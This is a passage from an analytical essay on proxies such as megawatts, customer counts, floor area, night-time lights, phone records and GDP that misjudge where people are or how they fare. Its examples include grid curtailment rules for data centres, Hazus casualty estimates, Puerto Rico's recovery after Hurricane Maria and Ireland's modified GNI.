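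A data centre that switches to its own generators relieves the grid of the same load as one that a utility disconnects, but it keeps computing and its users may notice nothing. Running the generators uses fuel, wears the machines and exposes neighbours to exhaust fumes. A site with no generator would have to shut down to give the same relief, and the federal orders do not require that, because they cover only backup generation.

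Data centres can switch to their own generators quickly, but not always when grid operators want them to. On 22 July, sites using nearly 3.9 gigawatts did so after a routine disturbance on the transmission network. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability* (2026) calls it the largest such transfer in PJM's history. That is about two-thirds of the 5.8 gigawatts of reserves that PJM had worried about in May, so these generators could help substantially in a shortage. But operators would need the reduction to happen in an orderly way, because nobody had coordinated the July switch and the sudden loss of demand disturbed voltage and frequency across the eastern grid.

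It also needs to know where the generators are. Before the summer, PJM (2026) was still asking utilities how many megawatts of large load could move to backup generation, and how quickly. PJM has since added the procedure to its emergency manual, effective 23 July (PJM, 2026), but the procedure still depends on a federal order being in force.

### What Texas requires

Texas has gone further by making large customers accept disconnection. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6*, in force since June 2025, requires utilities to have a protocol, and any equipment it needs, for curtailing certain customers during firm load shedding. The rule covers customers that connect at transmission voltage, the high voltage of the main network, after 31 December 2025. It sets no minimum size in megawatts and does not mention data centres. It therefore covers a data centre that connected in 2026 but not an identical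 one that connected in 2025.

The law makes two exceptions, one for the critical natural gas facilities that utilities had overlooked in 2021 and one for a "critical load industrial customer". Texas customer-protection rules use that term for an industrial customer whose loss of power would create a dangerous or life-threatening condition on its own premises. A chemical plant could qualify, but a data centre that handles emergency calls might not, because the people in danger would be elsewhere.

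Another part of the law does use size. It applies to new or expanded sites above 75 megawatts, a threshold the state's Public Utility Commission may lower. If such a site has backup generation for at least half of its demand, ERCOT can have the utility tell it to either run the generators or reduce its load, but only after ERCOT has used nearly all the reserves it can buy. Unlike the federal orders, the law lets the customer choose between the two. A site with generators for only 40% of its demand is exempt from this instruction but may still face the compulsory cuts that come later.

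S.B. 6 also creates a voluntary, paid service in which customers of 75 megawatts or more agree to reduce demand before an expected emergency, with at least 24 hours' notice. Participants must stay curtailed until the emergency alert ends or they can safely return. The law bars from the service any customer that already cuts back when wholesale prices rise. The data-centre rules that the commission adopted in September 2026 instead cover how large customers connect to the grid (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*).

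The strictest terms so far apply to data centres that share a connection with an existing power plant. In July 2026 the commission ruled on a 260-megawatt AI data centre planned in partnership with Google beside the Goodnight wind farm (White & Case, *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers*, 2026). In an emergency, the data centre must disconnect fully from the grid within 30 minutes of an instruction, without payment. ERCOT should give 60 minutes' notice when practicable.

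The developers objected that another data centre behind the same wind farm already had to give up 265.5 megawatts. The new site would bring the total to 525.5 megawatts, about twice what the wind farm can produce. They called this double-counting because they thought the law was meant only to replace the generation that the grid would lose. The commission replied that if one data centre shut down and the other did not, the second would absorb the wind power. ERCOT worried more broadly that companies could put a token generator beside an enormous data centre and leave most of the load outside ERCOT's control.

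The developers also argued that an abrupt shutdown could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk the developers had accepted in return for a faster connection. That is reasonable if the developers bear the losses, but it does not settle what should happen if the losses fall on people who rely on the servers and did not accept the risk.

The order also excludes the data centre's load from the calculation of how much the two local electric cooperatives must shed. This deals with the problem of the two utilities above, since the cooperatives' other customers no longer face deeper cuts because of the data centre. Wilden (2026), in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*, suggests the order could become an early template for similar projects.

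### PJM's attempt to put new data centres first

PJM proposed a more general rule in August 2026. It expected demand to grow by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, including 30 gigawatts from data centres, and new power plants were not keeping up. Its Interim Resource Adequacy Service would have let large new customers connect without bringing their own generation, provided they gave up grid power first in a shortage. According to Power Magazine, the rule would initially have covered sites with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts that entered service after 1 June 2027.

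PJM put this new step at alert level 1, so it would have come before the backup generators at level 3 and before PJM called on the customers it pays to reduce demand. According to the American Public Power Association (2026), PJM would have told each area to cut demand in proportion to its share of new large load without matching new generation. States could then have used a registry of large sites to identify the customers affected.

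The last part was a weak point because PJM had no authority to curtail individual sites and needed the states to cooperate, according to a Reuters report reposted in Slashdot's *US Grid Operator PJM Proposes Forcing Data Center Off Grid During Emergencies*. PJM could have told an area to shed 200 megawatts because of its data centres, but unless the state had singled them out, other customers there might have lost power instead.

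PJM's test was whether a site had brought enough new generation, regardless of whether anyone relied on the site. This may be a fair way to assign responsibility, on the defensible principle that whoever creates a shortage should bear it, but it is a poor way to find out who needs electricity. A hospital group's new data centre without a power plant would have lost power first, while a cryptocurrency mine with one would have stayed on.

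The plan is not in force. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reported on 12 October that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) had found that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory. In November PJM filed a different reform, which would study requests from large customers and new power plants in a single one-year review. According to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026), other operators' filings covered flexible demand, customers who bring their own capacity, and cost transparency.

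### Data centres as critical infrastructure

The British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024, a status that energy and water systems already had. The status mainly brings government support to prepare for and recover from serious incidents. It is based on the assumption that the country should keep these buildings running, the opposite of the assumption behind the American rules, but it does not by itself guarantee a site electricity during rationing.

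The case for protecting a data centre is that many people may depend on it even if almost nobody works there. Hospitals may keep patient records in one, shops may need one to take card payments, and emergency services may use one to handle calls. If it stops, people can be harmed even in places that still have power. There is a precedent in Texas, where utilities cut power to the gas facilities without knowing who depended on them and worsened the shortage they were trying to manage.

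On the other hand, a data centre with generators needs priority less than a home does, because it can keep running through an outage and most homes cannot. Some online services can also move their work to another region. The argument for protection is stronger in a long emergency, when fuel deliveries may fail, or for a service that runs in only one place. But it seems unlikely to justify protecting every data centre, including one that only trains AI models or mines cryptocurrency. Protecting them all would also leave everyone else without power for more of the time. In the rotation example, moving a tenth of the load onto the protected list raised the others' time without power from 33% to 40%.

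### Megawatts and customer types as proxies

A site's size is a useful measure of how much relief cutting its power will bring. An average Texan home used 1.8 kilowatt-hours in the one-hour outage that ERCOT studied, so cutting off one 75-megawatt site frees enough power for about 42,000 homes. An operator with half an hour to act will understandably prefer making one phone call to switching dozens of circuits. But just as a queue of cars measures only road space, a site's size doesn't show how many people the cut will hurt.

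Under a threshold of 50 or 75 megawatts, a 90-megawatt data centre that rents space to a hospital group, a payments company and an AI developer would lose power, while a 40-megawatt cryptocurrency mine would stay connected. Many people rely on the data centre, whereas the mine is automated. Lowering the threshold to 30 megawatts would include the mine, but the same rule would still apply to the hospital's records and the AI developer's training run.

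Thresholds also give companies a reason to stay just below them. PJM anticipated this and, in some configurations, would have added together affiliated sites within a mile of each other, but a company could still have avoided this by building them further apart.

Customer type fails in a different way. The federal exemptions explicitly protect a hospital's own generator, but its records may sit in a commercial data centre that is exempt only if somebody decides it is a "similar" facility. Exempting the whole data centre would protect too much if only 5 of its 90 megawatts supported urgent services, since the other 85 could supply about 47,000 homes. Even "residential" is a proxy, since it includes streets of empty holiday homes.

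Much of this information exists, but the grid operator does not have it. A meter measures how much power a data centre draws but not what its computers are doing, which can change by the hour. The site's owner may know which tenants can wait, but it has a commercial interest in describing them all as urgent. S.B. 6 requires utilities to confer with customers where feasible so that they shed load in a coordinated way. For the 90-megawatt site, that could mean pausing the training run and keeping the hospital's servers on, provided that somebody had identified beforehand which computers were running each.

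How precise a rule needs to be depends on what it requires sites to do. If an operator wrongly tells an important data centre to run on its generators, the site burns some diesel and pollutes the air, but a hospital that relies on it can still use its records. A size threshold is probably precise enough for that decision. If the same threshold decides which sites shut down completely, a mistake may disrupt care on a hospital ward before the operator learns that the site mattered.

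## Locating people after a disaster

Rescuers who arrive after an earthquake or a hurricane may not know where anybody is, whereas a utility that has to cut power can at least consult its list of hospitals. Phone networks often fail, debris blocks the roads, and people under a collapsed building usually cannot tell anyone they are there. In the first hours, emergency managers therefore have to guess where people are from what they already know about an area or can observe from a distance.

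Even a rough guess can be useful. FEMA's *Hazus Earthquake Model Technical Manual* (2024) describes the software the US Federal Emergency Management Agency uses to estimate earthquake losses. It gives the example of telling medical authorities whether to expect a few hundred people with life-threatening injuries or several thousand. The manual adds that after a real earthquake "there is no substitute for rapid surveys", but the first teams have to set off before anyone has done one.

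### Filling buildings by time of day

Hazus first estimates how badly an earthquake has damaged the buildings in each census tract, an area that typically has a few thousand residents. To turn damage into casualties, it also needs the number of people inside, which depends on the hour. The manual covers 2 a.m., 2 p.m. and 5 p.m. For factories and other industrial buildings at 2 p.m., the formula is

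people indoors = 0.90 × 0.80 × industrial workers.

The 0.80 is the share of the tract's industrial workers who are at work at that time, and the 0.90 is the share of those who are inside the building rather than out in the yard. Multiplying the two gives 72% of the workers indoors. The formulas for other buildings work the same way.

| Share of each group inside its buildings | 2 a.m. | 2 p.m. | 5 p.m. |
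|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | 10% | 72% | 45% |
| Commercial workers | 2% | 97% | 49% |
| Residents, in homes | 99% of night-time residents | 52.5% of daytime residents | 35% of night-time residents |

At 2 p.m., commercial buildings also receive 16% of the daytime residents, presumably because some are out shopping. FEMA lets users with better information change all these shares, though they have to edit a database table.

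The number of workers in Hazus comes from employers. Until 2022, the software used regional estimates derived from the census. FEMA's *Hazus 6.0 Baseline Data Updates* (2022) explains that Hazus then switched to records from a Census Bureau programme that links employers and households. The U.S. Census Bureau's *LODES Technical Document* (2024) describes the programme's public files, which count jobs by both where people live and where they work.

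Hazus gets these figures through the National Structure Inventory, a nationwide list of buildings that the US Army Corps of Engineers originally developed to study the effects of dam failures. *National Structure Inventory* (2022), a presentation by Lutz and Ryan, outlines how the Corps assigns people to buildings. The Corps uses the job records to shift people between home and work in each census block, which is roughly a city block. It then divides the people in a block among the buildings according to each building's number of housing units, employees or hospital beds.

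This use of job data has an advantage over counting payrolls because the population total comes from the census, and the job records only determine where the method places people during the day. If someone loses a job, the method counts them at home instead of dropping them from the total.

### A warehouse with 20 workers

Other methods estimate the number of people from floor area. An analyst might assume, for example, one person for every 100 square metres of warehouse. Governments have reasonably good data on floor area because it changes slowly and appears in aerial photographs and tax records, but it stays the same when the people leave.

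Suppose a warehouse has 40,000 square metres of floor and 400 workers, and the owner installs robots and keeps only 20 of the workers. The Hazus class for wholesale trade includes warehouses, according to NHERI SimCenter, which develops software for simulating natural hazards. Hazus therefore treats the building as commercial, and its commercial formula places 0.99 × 0.98, or about 97%, of the workers indoors at 2 p.m.

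| Estimate of people inside at 2 p.m. | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial formula, up-to-date job records | 388 | 19 |
| Commercial formula, old job records | 388 | 388 |
| Floor area, one person per 100 m² | 400 | 400 |

If the building were a factory, the industrial formula would give 288 people before and 14 after. Either way, the job-based estimate changes as soon as the records are updated, while the floor-area estimate stays the same until somebody changes the assumed density.

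The error matters because Hazus multiplies the number of occupants by the chance that each of them is hurt. Suppose that the warehouse has precast concrete walls and that the earthquake damages it beyond repair, the worst of the manual's damage states. The manual assumes that 15% of such buildings collapse. It also assumes that 10% of the people in a collapsed building die, compared with 0.01% of those in a building that remains standing. The expected number of deaths among N occupants is then

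N × (0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.015N.

The warehouse would have about 0.3 expected deaths with 19 people inside, but about six with the 400 people its floor area implies. An apartment building of the same construction with 100 people inside would have 1.5 expected deaths. A coordinator with one rescue team and a floor-area estimate would therefore send the team to the warehouse, although the apartment building should come first.

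Old job records would cause a second error. Suppose all 380 former workers live in the same tract and spend their days there. Hazus should now place about 200 of them in their homes at 2 p.m. and about 60 in commercial buildings. Until the records are updated, it would still count them in the warehouse instead of where they actually are.

Even when a total is up to date, dividing it among buildings can put people in the wrong place. Suppose the warehouse shares its census block with a shop that employs 100 people, so that the block has 120 workers after the robots arrive. If the new total is divided using a list that still shows 400 employees at the warehouse and 100 at the shop, the warehouse receives four-fifths of the 120, or 96 people, and the shop receives only 24. The estimate correctly reflects the block's loss of workers but places most of the shop's staff in the warehouse.

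Automation can reduce some errors. At 2 a.m., the Hazus commercial formula places only 2% of workers in the building, or eight out of 400. If the old warehouse had a night shift of 100, the formula would have undercounted it by 92. Once robots replace the night shift, the formula is nearly right.

These calculations do not show that rescuers have ever gone to an automated building by mistake. FEMA reports that the method's estimates were reasonably close to the actual casualties in several earthquakes, including Loma Prieta in 1989, Northridge in 1994 and Nisqually in 2001. That gives some support to the casualty rates, but the comparison dates from 2001 and does not show how well the method would work for a largely automated warehouse.

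Population estimates may be slowest to reflect automation in the places with the poorest records. For its tsunami model, FEMA's *Hazus Inventory Technical Manual* takes daytime population from employer records in California, Oregon, Washington, Alaska and Hawaii. The source data lacks these figures for Puerto Rico, Guam and the other territories, so FEMA distributes their daytime population among buildings by floor area and type of use. If a warehouse in Honolulu were automated, the next update could remove the workers who are no longer there, but an automated warehouse in San Juan would keep its share of the local population for as long as the building stood.

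Better maps of buildings do not solve this. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which maps American buildings for a FEMA-supported project, now uses an AI model to find structures and a separate model with a synthetic population to estimate how many people are in them. The first model can locate a new warehouse accurately without providing any information about its staff.

Buildings work better for locating people who have already been counted. The US Geological Survey's *Daysymetric Mapping Using National Structure Inventory* (January 2026) does this for people who use medical equipment such as wheelchairs. The code starts with the number of such people in each postal area. It distributes them over residential buildings, excluding hotels and giving more weight to buildings expected to have more residents, and then adds them up by county. A new warehouse therefore cannot add anyone to the total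 or shift anyone away from residential buildings. However, the method shows only where these people live, which may not be where they are at 2 p.m.

### Lights seen from orbit

Responders can use buildings to infer where people probably were before a disaster, and satellites can show what has changed since. Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut power to 1.5 million customers. When about 5% of the island had electricity, Sloat reported on the website Inverse that NASA had released satellite maps of nighttime lights to help the National Guard and FEMA focus their efforts.

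Román, Stokes and colleagues (2019), in *Satellite-based assessment of electricity restoration efforts in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria*, later used such images to follow the recovery for 195 days. The satellite measures light in squares 500 metres wide. They removed moonlight, haze and other disturbances, and then used daytime images of built-up land to sharpen the result to 30 metres. They divided the period into three stages of about 60 days and calculated

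days without electricity = Σ (1 − Lᵢ / L₀) × Dᵢ,

where L₀ is the brightness before the hurricane, Lᵢ the brightness in stage i, and Dᵢ the length of that stage in days. A neighbourhood with 20% of its normal light in the first stage, 60% in the second and 80% in the third would score 48 + 24 + 12 = 84 days. The figure is therefore an equivalent, since a home that had power for half of every night would get the same score as one that had none for half of the period.

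Light across the island initially fell by 80%. Rural municipalities went without electricity for an average of 131 days and urban ones for 115. To estimate the effect on people from the light data, Román and colleagues multiplied the days without electricity by the number of households in the census. This gave a total loss of 3.9 billion customer-hours, or about 108 days for each of 1.5 million customers.

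Román and colleagues checked the satellite figures against reports from the island's power company. The two series had a correlation of 0.84 and differed by 17.9% on average. Most of the light the satellite recorded came from street lamps, which often come back later than schools, hospitals and businesses. The satellite also passes at night, so it misses power that people have only during the day. The team warns against using the maps to judge individual buildings.

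Despite these limits, the satellite's data has advantages over the utilities' own. Utilities often rely on customers to phone in outages, which is difficult when the phones are dead. Román and colleagues cite a study of 109 developing countries in which utilities reported, on average, only 15% of the outages that customers did. Satellites also record lights powered by solar panels and private generators, which utilities do not monitor.

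But people's lives may not have recovered when the lights have. *Social media usage reveals recovery of small businesses after natural hazard events* estimated the length of Puerto Rico's disruption from three measures by finding the bend where each curve returned to normal. Satellite brightness gave 134 days and electricity sales gave 128, but cruise passengers arriving in San Juan gave only 97. Tourists can return to a port while much of the island is still dark. An agency that ended its aid when cruise arrivals recovered would have stopped more than a month before the lights recovered.

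### Gas flares

Bright light without people is an old problem in satellite data. Oil producers burn off natural gas that they cannot profitably use or sell, and a flare in a nearly empty desert may look brighter from orbit than a town. In the model from the first section, the flare is M, activity without people. This case of decoupling is already documented. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012) left out areas with gas flares when they used night-time lights to estimate economic growth in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*.

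A flare would cause a different problem after a storm by making the outage look shorter. Suppose a town produces 100 units of light and a flare in the same square of the map produces 900. The storm cuts power to every home for 60 days, but the flare keeps burning. Total brightness falls from 1,000 to 900, so the formula above gives 0.1 × 60, or six days without electricity, instead of the 60 that residents experienced.

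Analysts can usually remove the light of flares from the data because a flame is much hotter than a lamp and gives off more infrared light, and because oil fields stay in one place. The light of an automated freight yard with its own generators would be harder to remove, since its lamps look like any other lamps. If the yard produced half of the light in its square, 60 days of darkness in the surrounding homes would appear as 30. Román and colleagues did not report such a case in Puerto Rico, so applying the problem of flares to automated sites is an inference.

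Automation could also make light a better measure of people at some sites. Robots that navigate by laser do not need lamps, so a warehouse may go dark when it automates. But somebody comparing images from before and after a storm might mistake the dark building for one that had lost power.

### Messages, phones and payments

Phones and bank cards seem to track people more closely than lamps do, because somebody usually has to use them. Researchers had an early chance to test this on a large scale when Hurricane Sandy struck the north-eastern United States in October 2012. *Rapid assessment of disaster damage using social media activity* (Kryvasheyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 50 million Twitter messages from before, during and after the storm. Among 50 metropolitan areas, those closer to the storm's path produced more messages about it. Within the affected region, places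 with more messages per resident also tended to have more damage per resident.

This evidence is useful because the comparison was with actual losses, not other online data. But a correlation across many places can hide severe errors in a few of them. *The Hidden Biases in Big Data* (Kate Crawford, 2013) notes that most of the messages about Sandy came from Manhattan, where many people had smartphones and used Twitter. Far fewer came from Breezy Point, Coney Island and Rockaway, which the storm hit harder. As the blackout went on, phone batteries ran out and even fewer people there could post.

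A lack of messages from a neighbourhood may therefore mean that nothing happened, that everyone left in time, or that the people who stayed have no power. In the model, either H or q may have fallen to zero, and a responder who sees only A cannot tell which.

Phone networks provide a broader signal than public posts, because each call reveals the phone's approximate location. After the Haitian earthquake of January 2010, Bengtsson, Lu and colleagues (2011) tracked the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards in *Improved response to disasters and outbreaks by tracking population movements with mobile phone network data*. They estimated that 630,000 people who had been in Port-au-Prince on the day of the earthquake had left within 19 days. The pattern of where people went closely matched a large household survey that the United Nations Population Fund carried out afterwards. Most of these methods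 need this kind of check on the ground, although the survey came too late to help anyone in the first weeks.

To estimate the number of people from SIM cards, an analyst has to assume how many people each card represents. This assumption can fail because cars, electricity meters and vending machines now have SIM cards too. Suppose a city has 100,000 active cards, of which 20,000 are in meters, and half of the residents flee. The number of active cards in the city falls by 40,000, so the analyst concludes that 40% of the people have left instead of 50%. Leaving out cards that never move would correct this, but it would also leave out the phones of people who cannot get out of bed, who may be most in need of rescue.

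An analyst with only call records could exclude most of the meters, because they send data and do not make calls. So this failure is avoidable. It is also, again, an inference, because the Haitian study did not find it. The more obvious gap was people who had no phone, shared one, or had lost theirs in the rubble. The same gap matters when governments use phone data to choose who receives cash aid.

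Payment records are better evidence of what people can do than of where they are. Hurricane Odile hit the Mexican state of Baja California Sur in September 2014. In *Measuring Economic Resilience to Natural Disasters with Big Economic Transaction Data* (2016), the bank BBVA and UN Global Pulse, a United Nations initiative on data for development, studied card payments and cash withdrawals by the bank's customers. They defined recovery as the time a community's number of transactions took to return to normal, which ranged from 2 to 40 days. They also measured how much more people spent on food and petrol before the storm, which shows how well a community was able to prepare.

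Among people with bank accounts, those with lower incomes returned to normal spending sooner. The storm may have disrupted them less, or they may have had no stock of food at home and had to go shopping as soon as a shop opened, whereas richer customers could wait or had left the state. Relief agencies cannot tell from the number of transactions which explanation is right, and an agency that treated a quick return to spending as a sign of low need might withdraw help from the wrong people. People without bank accounts do not appear in the data at all.

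Automated payments could make this worse, because a subscription that renews itself looks like a customer who is back to normal. Counting only purchases made in person would avoid much of that error. The study's cash withdrawals are even less prone to it, since someone has to be at the machine to make one.

### Repairing power by the number of customers

Once responders know which areas have no power, utilities have to decide where to restore it first. Hospitals, police and fire stations, and communications usually take priority. After that, according to Román and colleagues, the standard practice is to reconnect the most customers in the least time. This rule is sensible if each customer is a household, but a customer is an account, usually one meter, and the number of people who share a meter varies widely. A block of flats with 200 residents and a single meter counts as one customer, and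 so does a phone mast, where nobody lives.

Suppose that a utility has one crew and three repairs to make, each of which takes four hours.

| Repair | Customers | People without power |
|---|---|---|
| Business park with 60 automated units | 60 | 10 |
| Street of 40 houses | 40 | 100 |
| Block of flats on a single meter | 1 | 200 |

If the crew starts with the most customers, it reaches the business park first and the flats last. The people in the three places together wait 10 × 4 + 100 × 8 + 200 × 12 = 3,240 person-hours. If it starts with the most people, it repairs the flats first and the business park last, and the total is 200 × 4 + 100 × 8 + 10 × 12 = 1,720 person-hours. The same crew does the same work in the same 12 hours, but people spend 47% less time in the dark. (Counting hours equally still understates the harm of a long wait if suffering grows faster than time, which is the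 idea behind deprivation costs.)

The Puerto Rican data show that counting customers affects how long people wait for power, although the data do not involve machines. In almost every municipality, areas with less dense housing waited longer. In Ponce, the urban area went without electricity for 96 days on average and the rest of the municipality for 148. Román and colleagues also found that households whose power came back in the first stage earned almost twice as much as those in the second or third.

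Newer and more expensive developments in Puerto Rico often have underground lines and a single connection for the whole community, so one repair restores many customers. Poorer neighbourhoods more often have older overhead lines with several connections, so each repair restores fewer. The researchers did not conclude that the utility had deliberately favoured the rich. The rule had the opposite effect in a few municipalities, such as Mayagüez, where poorer people live closer to the centre or in apartment buildings. The results for older people also varied by place.

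The delay can be fatal because power cuts can stop dialysis and breathing machines and spoil medicines that need refrigeration. According to Román and colleagues, 64 people died directly from the hurricane, while estimates of additional deaths associated with the long loss of power and other basic services range from 700 to 8,400.

Researchers have observed this failure, but it was caused by housing density and wiring, not automation. It is unknown whether automated sites have moved ahead of homes in any repair queue. This seems plausible, because every separately metered charger, pump or storage unit adds a customer without adding a resident, but it depends on where those meters are. If they are on the same circuits as homes, they may speed up the repair of both.

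Putting unstaffed sites last would not always be right either. As with data centres, thousands of people may depend on a phone mast or a pumping station with nobody inside. A utility that counted only the people behind each meter would give these sites a weight of zero.

### AI damage maps

Researchers were training AI models to find damaged buildings in satellite images well before 2025, and responders still use such models for a quick first overview. After the magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab trained a model on satellite images of Mandalay. It identified 515 buildings with 80% to 100% damage and another 1,524 with 20% to 80% damage. Surveyors on foot would have needed far longer to cover the city. Microsoft described the result as a preliminary guide that people would have to verify on the ground.

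Evidence supports that caution. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) compared damage labels from satellite and drone images of the same 15,814 buildings, all affected by Hurricanes Harvey, Michael or Ian. The two sets of labels disagreed for about 29% of the buildings, and the satellite labels showed significantly less damage. Developers use labels of this kind to train and test AI systems, so a model could match its satellite labels perfectly and still miss damage visible from a drone. Neither a drone nor a satellite can see inside a building whose lower floors have failed under an intact roof.

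These errors concern damage, not automation. But a rescue coordinator looking for people must combine the damage map with an estimate of who was inside the buildings, and a better map doesn't improve that estimate. An accurate AI model would mark the automated warehouse as one of the largest wrecked buildings in the district. To learn that only 20 people worked there, the coordinator would need recent job records or somebody who could reach the owner.

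## GDP when output needs fewer people

Economists sometimes estimate economic growth from night-time lights where official statistics are poor. Growth is itself a proxy, because politicians and voters tend to read a rising gross domestic product (GDP) as a sign that people are living better. Some allocation rules also use GDP directly. The EU, for example, limits government debt and deficits to percentages of GDP, so a country with a higher GDP may borrow more.

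GDP is the total gross value added (output minus bought-in goods and services) of a country's producers in a given period. As the OECD (2016) explains, this value added consists of the pay of employees and a surplus for the owners of capital. Leaving aside some taxes and the income of the self-employed,

GDP = wages + profits.

GDP does not measure whether people are better off. Simon Kuznets, who created the measure in the 1930s, warned of this at the time, according to Tax Research UK (2026). For example, a dinner adds more to GDP if a restaurant cooks it than if a parent does.

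GDP tracked living standards reasonably well because companies needed people in order to produce more and paid them a large part of the proceeds. Total wages equal λ × GDP, where λ is labour's share of income, so wages grow as fast as output as long as λ is steady. If λ falls from 56% to 46%, GDP has to grow by about 22% for workers as a group to earn as much as they did before.

### Ireland's 26% year

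In 2015, before AI was a factor, Ireland's GDP grew far faster than its employment, physical capital or household incomes. In July 2016 its Central Statistics Office raised its estimate of GDP growth for 2015 from 7% to about 26%. *Irish GDP Growth in 2015* (Khder, Montornès and Ragache, 2020) attributes most of the revision to a few multinationals that had moved some €300 billion of intangible assets, such as patents and software, into their Irish units. Irish tax rules favoured such moves.

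Suppose an Irish unit of a multinational owns the design of a phone. It pays a factory in a second country €200 to supply and assemble each phone, then sells it in a third country for €500. The phone never enters Ireland, but the Irish unit owns it until the sale, so statisticians record an Irish export and the €300 difference counts toward Irish GDP. If a foreign affiliate owned the design instead, the Irish unit would have to pay royalties for it, which would lower Irish GDP, according to an official answer recorded by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2016). Khder and colleagues found that exports of this kind grew by €60 billion in a single year, more than two-thirds of the increase in all goods exports.

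The OECD defended the figure. International rules assign production to whoever bears the risks and gains the rewards of owning the assets, and control over the assets seemed to have moved to Ireland. The OECD also thought few people would have objected if the companies had moved physical capital instead, ideally for use alongside Irish employees. That is probably true, but a factory full of robots is also physical capital, and it could raise GDP while affecting local wages almost as little as a patent does.

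### Taking out what belongs to foreigners

Ireland already published gross national income (GNI), which subtracts the income that foreign owners earn in the country and adds what residents earn abroad. Lane (2017), in *Opening statement by Governor Philip R. Lane*, explained why GNI no longer worked. He was governor of the central bank and had chaired a review of Ireland's economic statistics.

One problem was depreciation, the value that assets lose as they age. Suppose a foreign-owned unit earns €100 million in a year, before subtracting a €40 million loss in the value of its patents. Statisticians record only the remaining €60 million as profit that belongs abroad, so GNI includes the €40 million even though the foreign owner bears the loss and Irish residents receive nothing. The other problem came from companies that had moved their headquarters to Ireland while most of their shareholders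 lived elsewhere. Dividends to those shareholders reduced GNI, but profits the companies kept did not.

Lane's group recommended subtracting both items. The result is modified gross national income, written GNI\*. The CSO's *GNI\* and De-Globalised Results* gives these figures for 2025:

| | € billion |
|---|---|
| GDP | 602.4 |
| Net flows of income abroad | −172.4 |
| GNI | 430.0 |
| Depreciation on imported research and traded intellectual property | −69.4 |
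| Income of companies that moved their headquarters to Ireland | −16.3 |
| Depreciation on leased aircraft | −10.3 |
| Modified GNI | 334.0 |

Modified GNI was 55.4% of GDP, down from 57.2% in 2024. CSO figures show that in 2015 GDP rose by 35% in current prices, from €194.8 billion to €262.8 billion, while modified GNI rose by 9%. The two can also move in opposite directions. In 2023, after adjusting for prices, GDP fell by 3.3% and modified GNI grew by 6.1%. In 2025, according to the CSO's *Key Findings* (2026), GDP grew by 8.0%, modified GNI by 4.7% and personal spending by only 2.6%.

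The choice of measure affects how safe the government's finances look. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Supporting items Fiscal Assessment Report June 2026* (2026) puts government debt at 61.7% of modified GNI in 2025, slightly above the EU's 60% limit. The same debt is only about 34% of GDP, the measure the EU rules use. Lane also recommended a reliable measure of the economy's size for judging whether banks were lending too much.

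Modified GNI is an example of *re-anchoring*, which means changing a measure so that it follows people again. Lane's group wanted it to supplement GDP, not replace it, because other countries still needed figures they could compare with their own.

### Machines owned at home

The correction works by removing income that belongs to people abroad, so it would not detect automation by an Irish owner. Suppose a factory adds €100 million of value a year and pays €60 million of it in wages. The owner then installs machines that produce the same output, and the wage bill falls to €5 million. Ignoring tax and depreciation, the measures change as follows:

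| € million | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 5 |
| GDP | 100 | 100 |
| Modified GNI, foreign owner | 60 | 5 |
| Modified GNI, Irish owner | 100 | 100 |

Modified GNI falls along with wages if the owner is foreign, but stays at 100 if the owner is Irish, whether the profits go to one family or to a pension fund with a million members. Net national income, which other countries also publish, would not reflect how widely profits are shared either, since the CSO (2023) describes it as largely domestic profits, employees' pay and taxes.

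Irish people did gain something from production in which hardly any of them took part, because multinationals pay corporation tax in Ireland. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council estimates that the state would run a deficit without the part of these receipts it considers high-risk. But people gained far less than one would expect from GDP, and the gains came through the government's budget instead of wages.

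### How much of America's growth came from AI?

Many of the largest AI companies are American, so subtracting foreign owners' income would show little about how far AI's gains spread within the United States. The dispute in the United States has been about foreign equipment. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software was 4% of GDP but accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Without it, GDP would have grown at an annual rate of 0.1%, according to the post quoted in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, put AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth at "basically zero".

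The two figures differ mainly because of how they treat imports. Economists can calculate GDP by adding up spending:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports.

If a company installs $100 million of servers and $90 million of that equipment is imported, investment rises by $100 million and imports by $90 million, so GDP rises by only $10 million. Furman's calculation would count the full $100 million, and Hatzius's only the $10 million left after subtracting imports. Hatzius explained in an interview quoted by Futurism that most AI equipment is imported. Furman's categories are also broader than AI, because they include ordinary office computers and software.

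A percentage of growth can change sharply when growth is close to zero. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, first estimated that the economy grew at an annual rate of 1.4% in the last quarter of 2025, then halved its estimate to 0.7%. The increase in AI-related spending, as counted in MishTalk's *How Much Did AI Spending Contribute to Revised Fourth-Quarter 2025 GDP?*, shrank much less, from $81 billion to about $74 billion. The blog's estimate of AI's share of growth, which ignores imports, ended up above 100%.

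More recent estimates are less extreme. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that economists at the Federal Reserve Board found AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026, about a third of the total. Net imports of computers and parts alone had subtracted 0.45 points. For the second quarter, Knightley, an economist at ING, attributed 50.2% of growth over the previous year to technology investment, before subtracting imports.

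These figures measure spending on servers and data centre construction, not what AI produces. That spending adds to growth only while it is rising. If companies spent the same amount next year as this year, its contribution to growth would fall to zero, even though more machines than ever would be running.

### An island of machines

Output is harder to measure than investment. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, imagine that all American AI sits on an island. The island buys electricity and labour from the human economy, sells AI services to it, and invests in training better models. Its GDP is

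AI GDP = training + AI services − electricity − labour.

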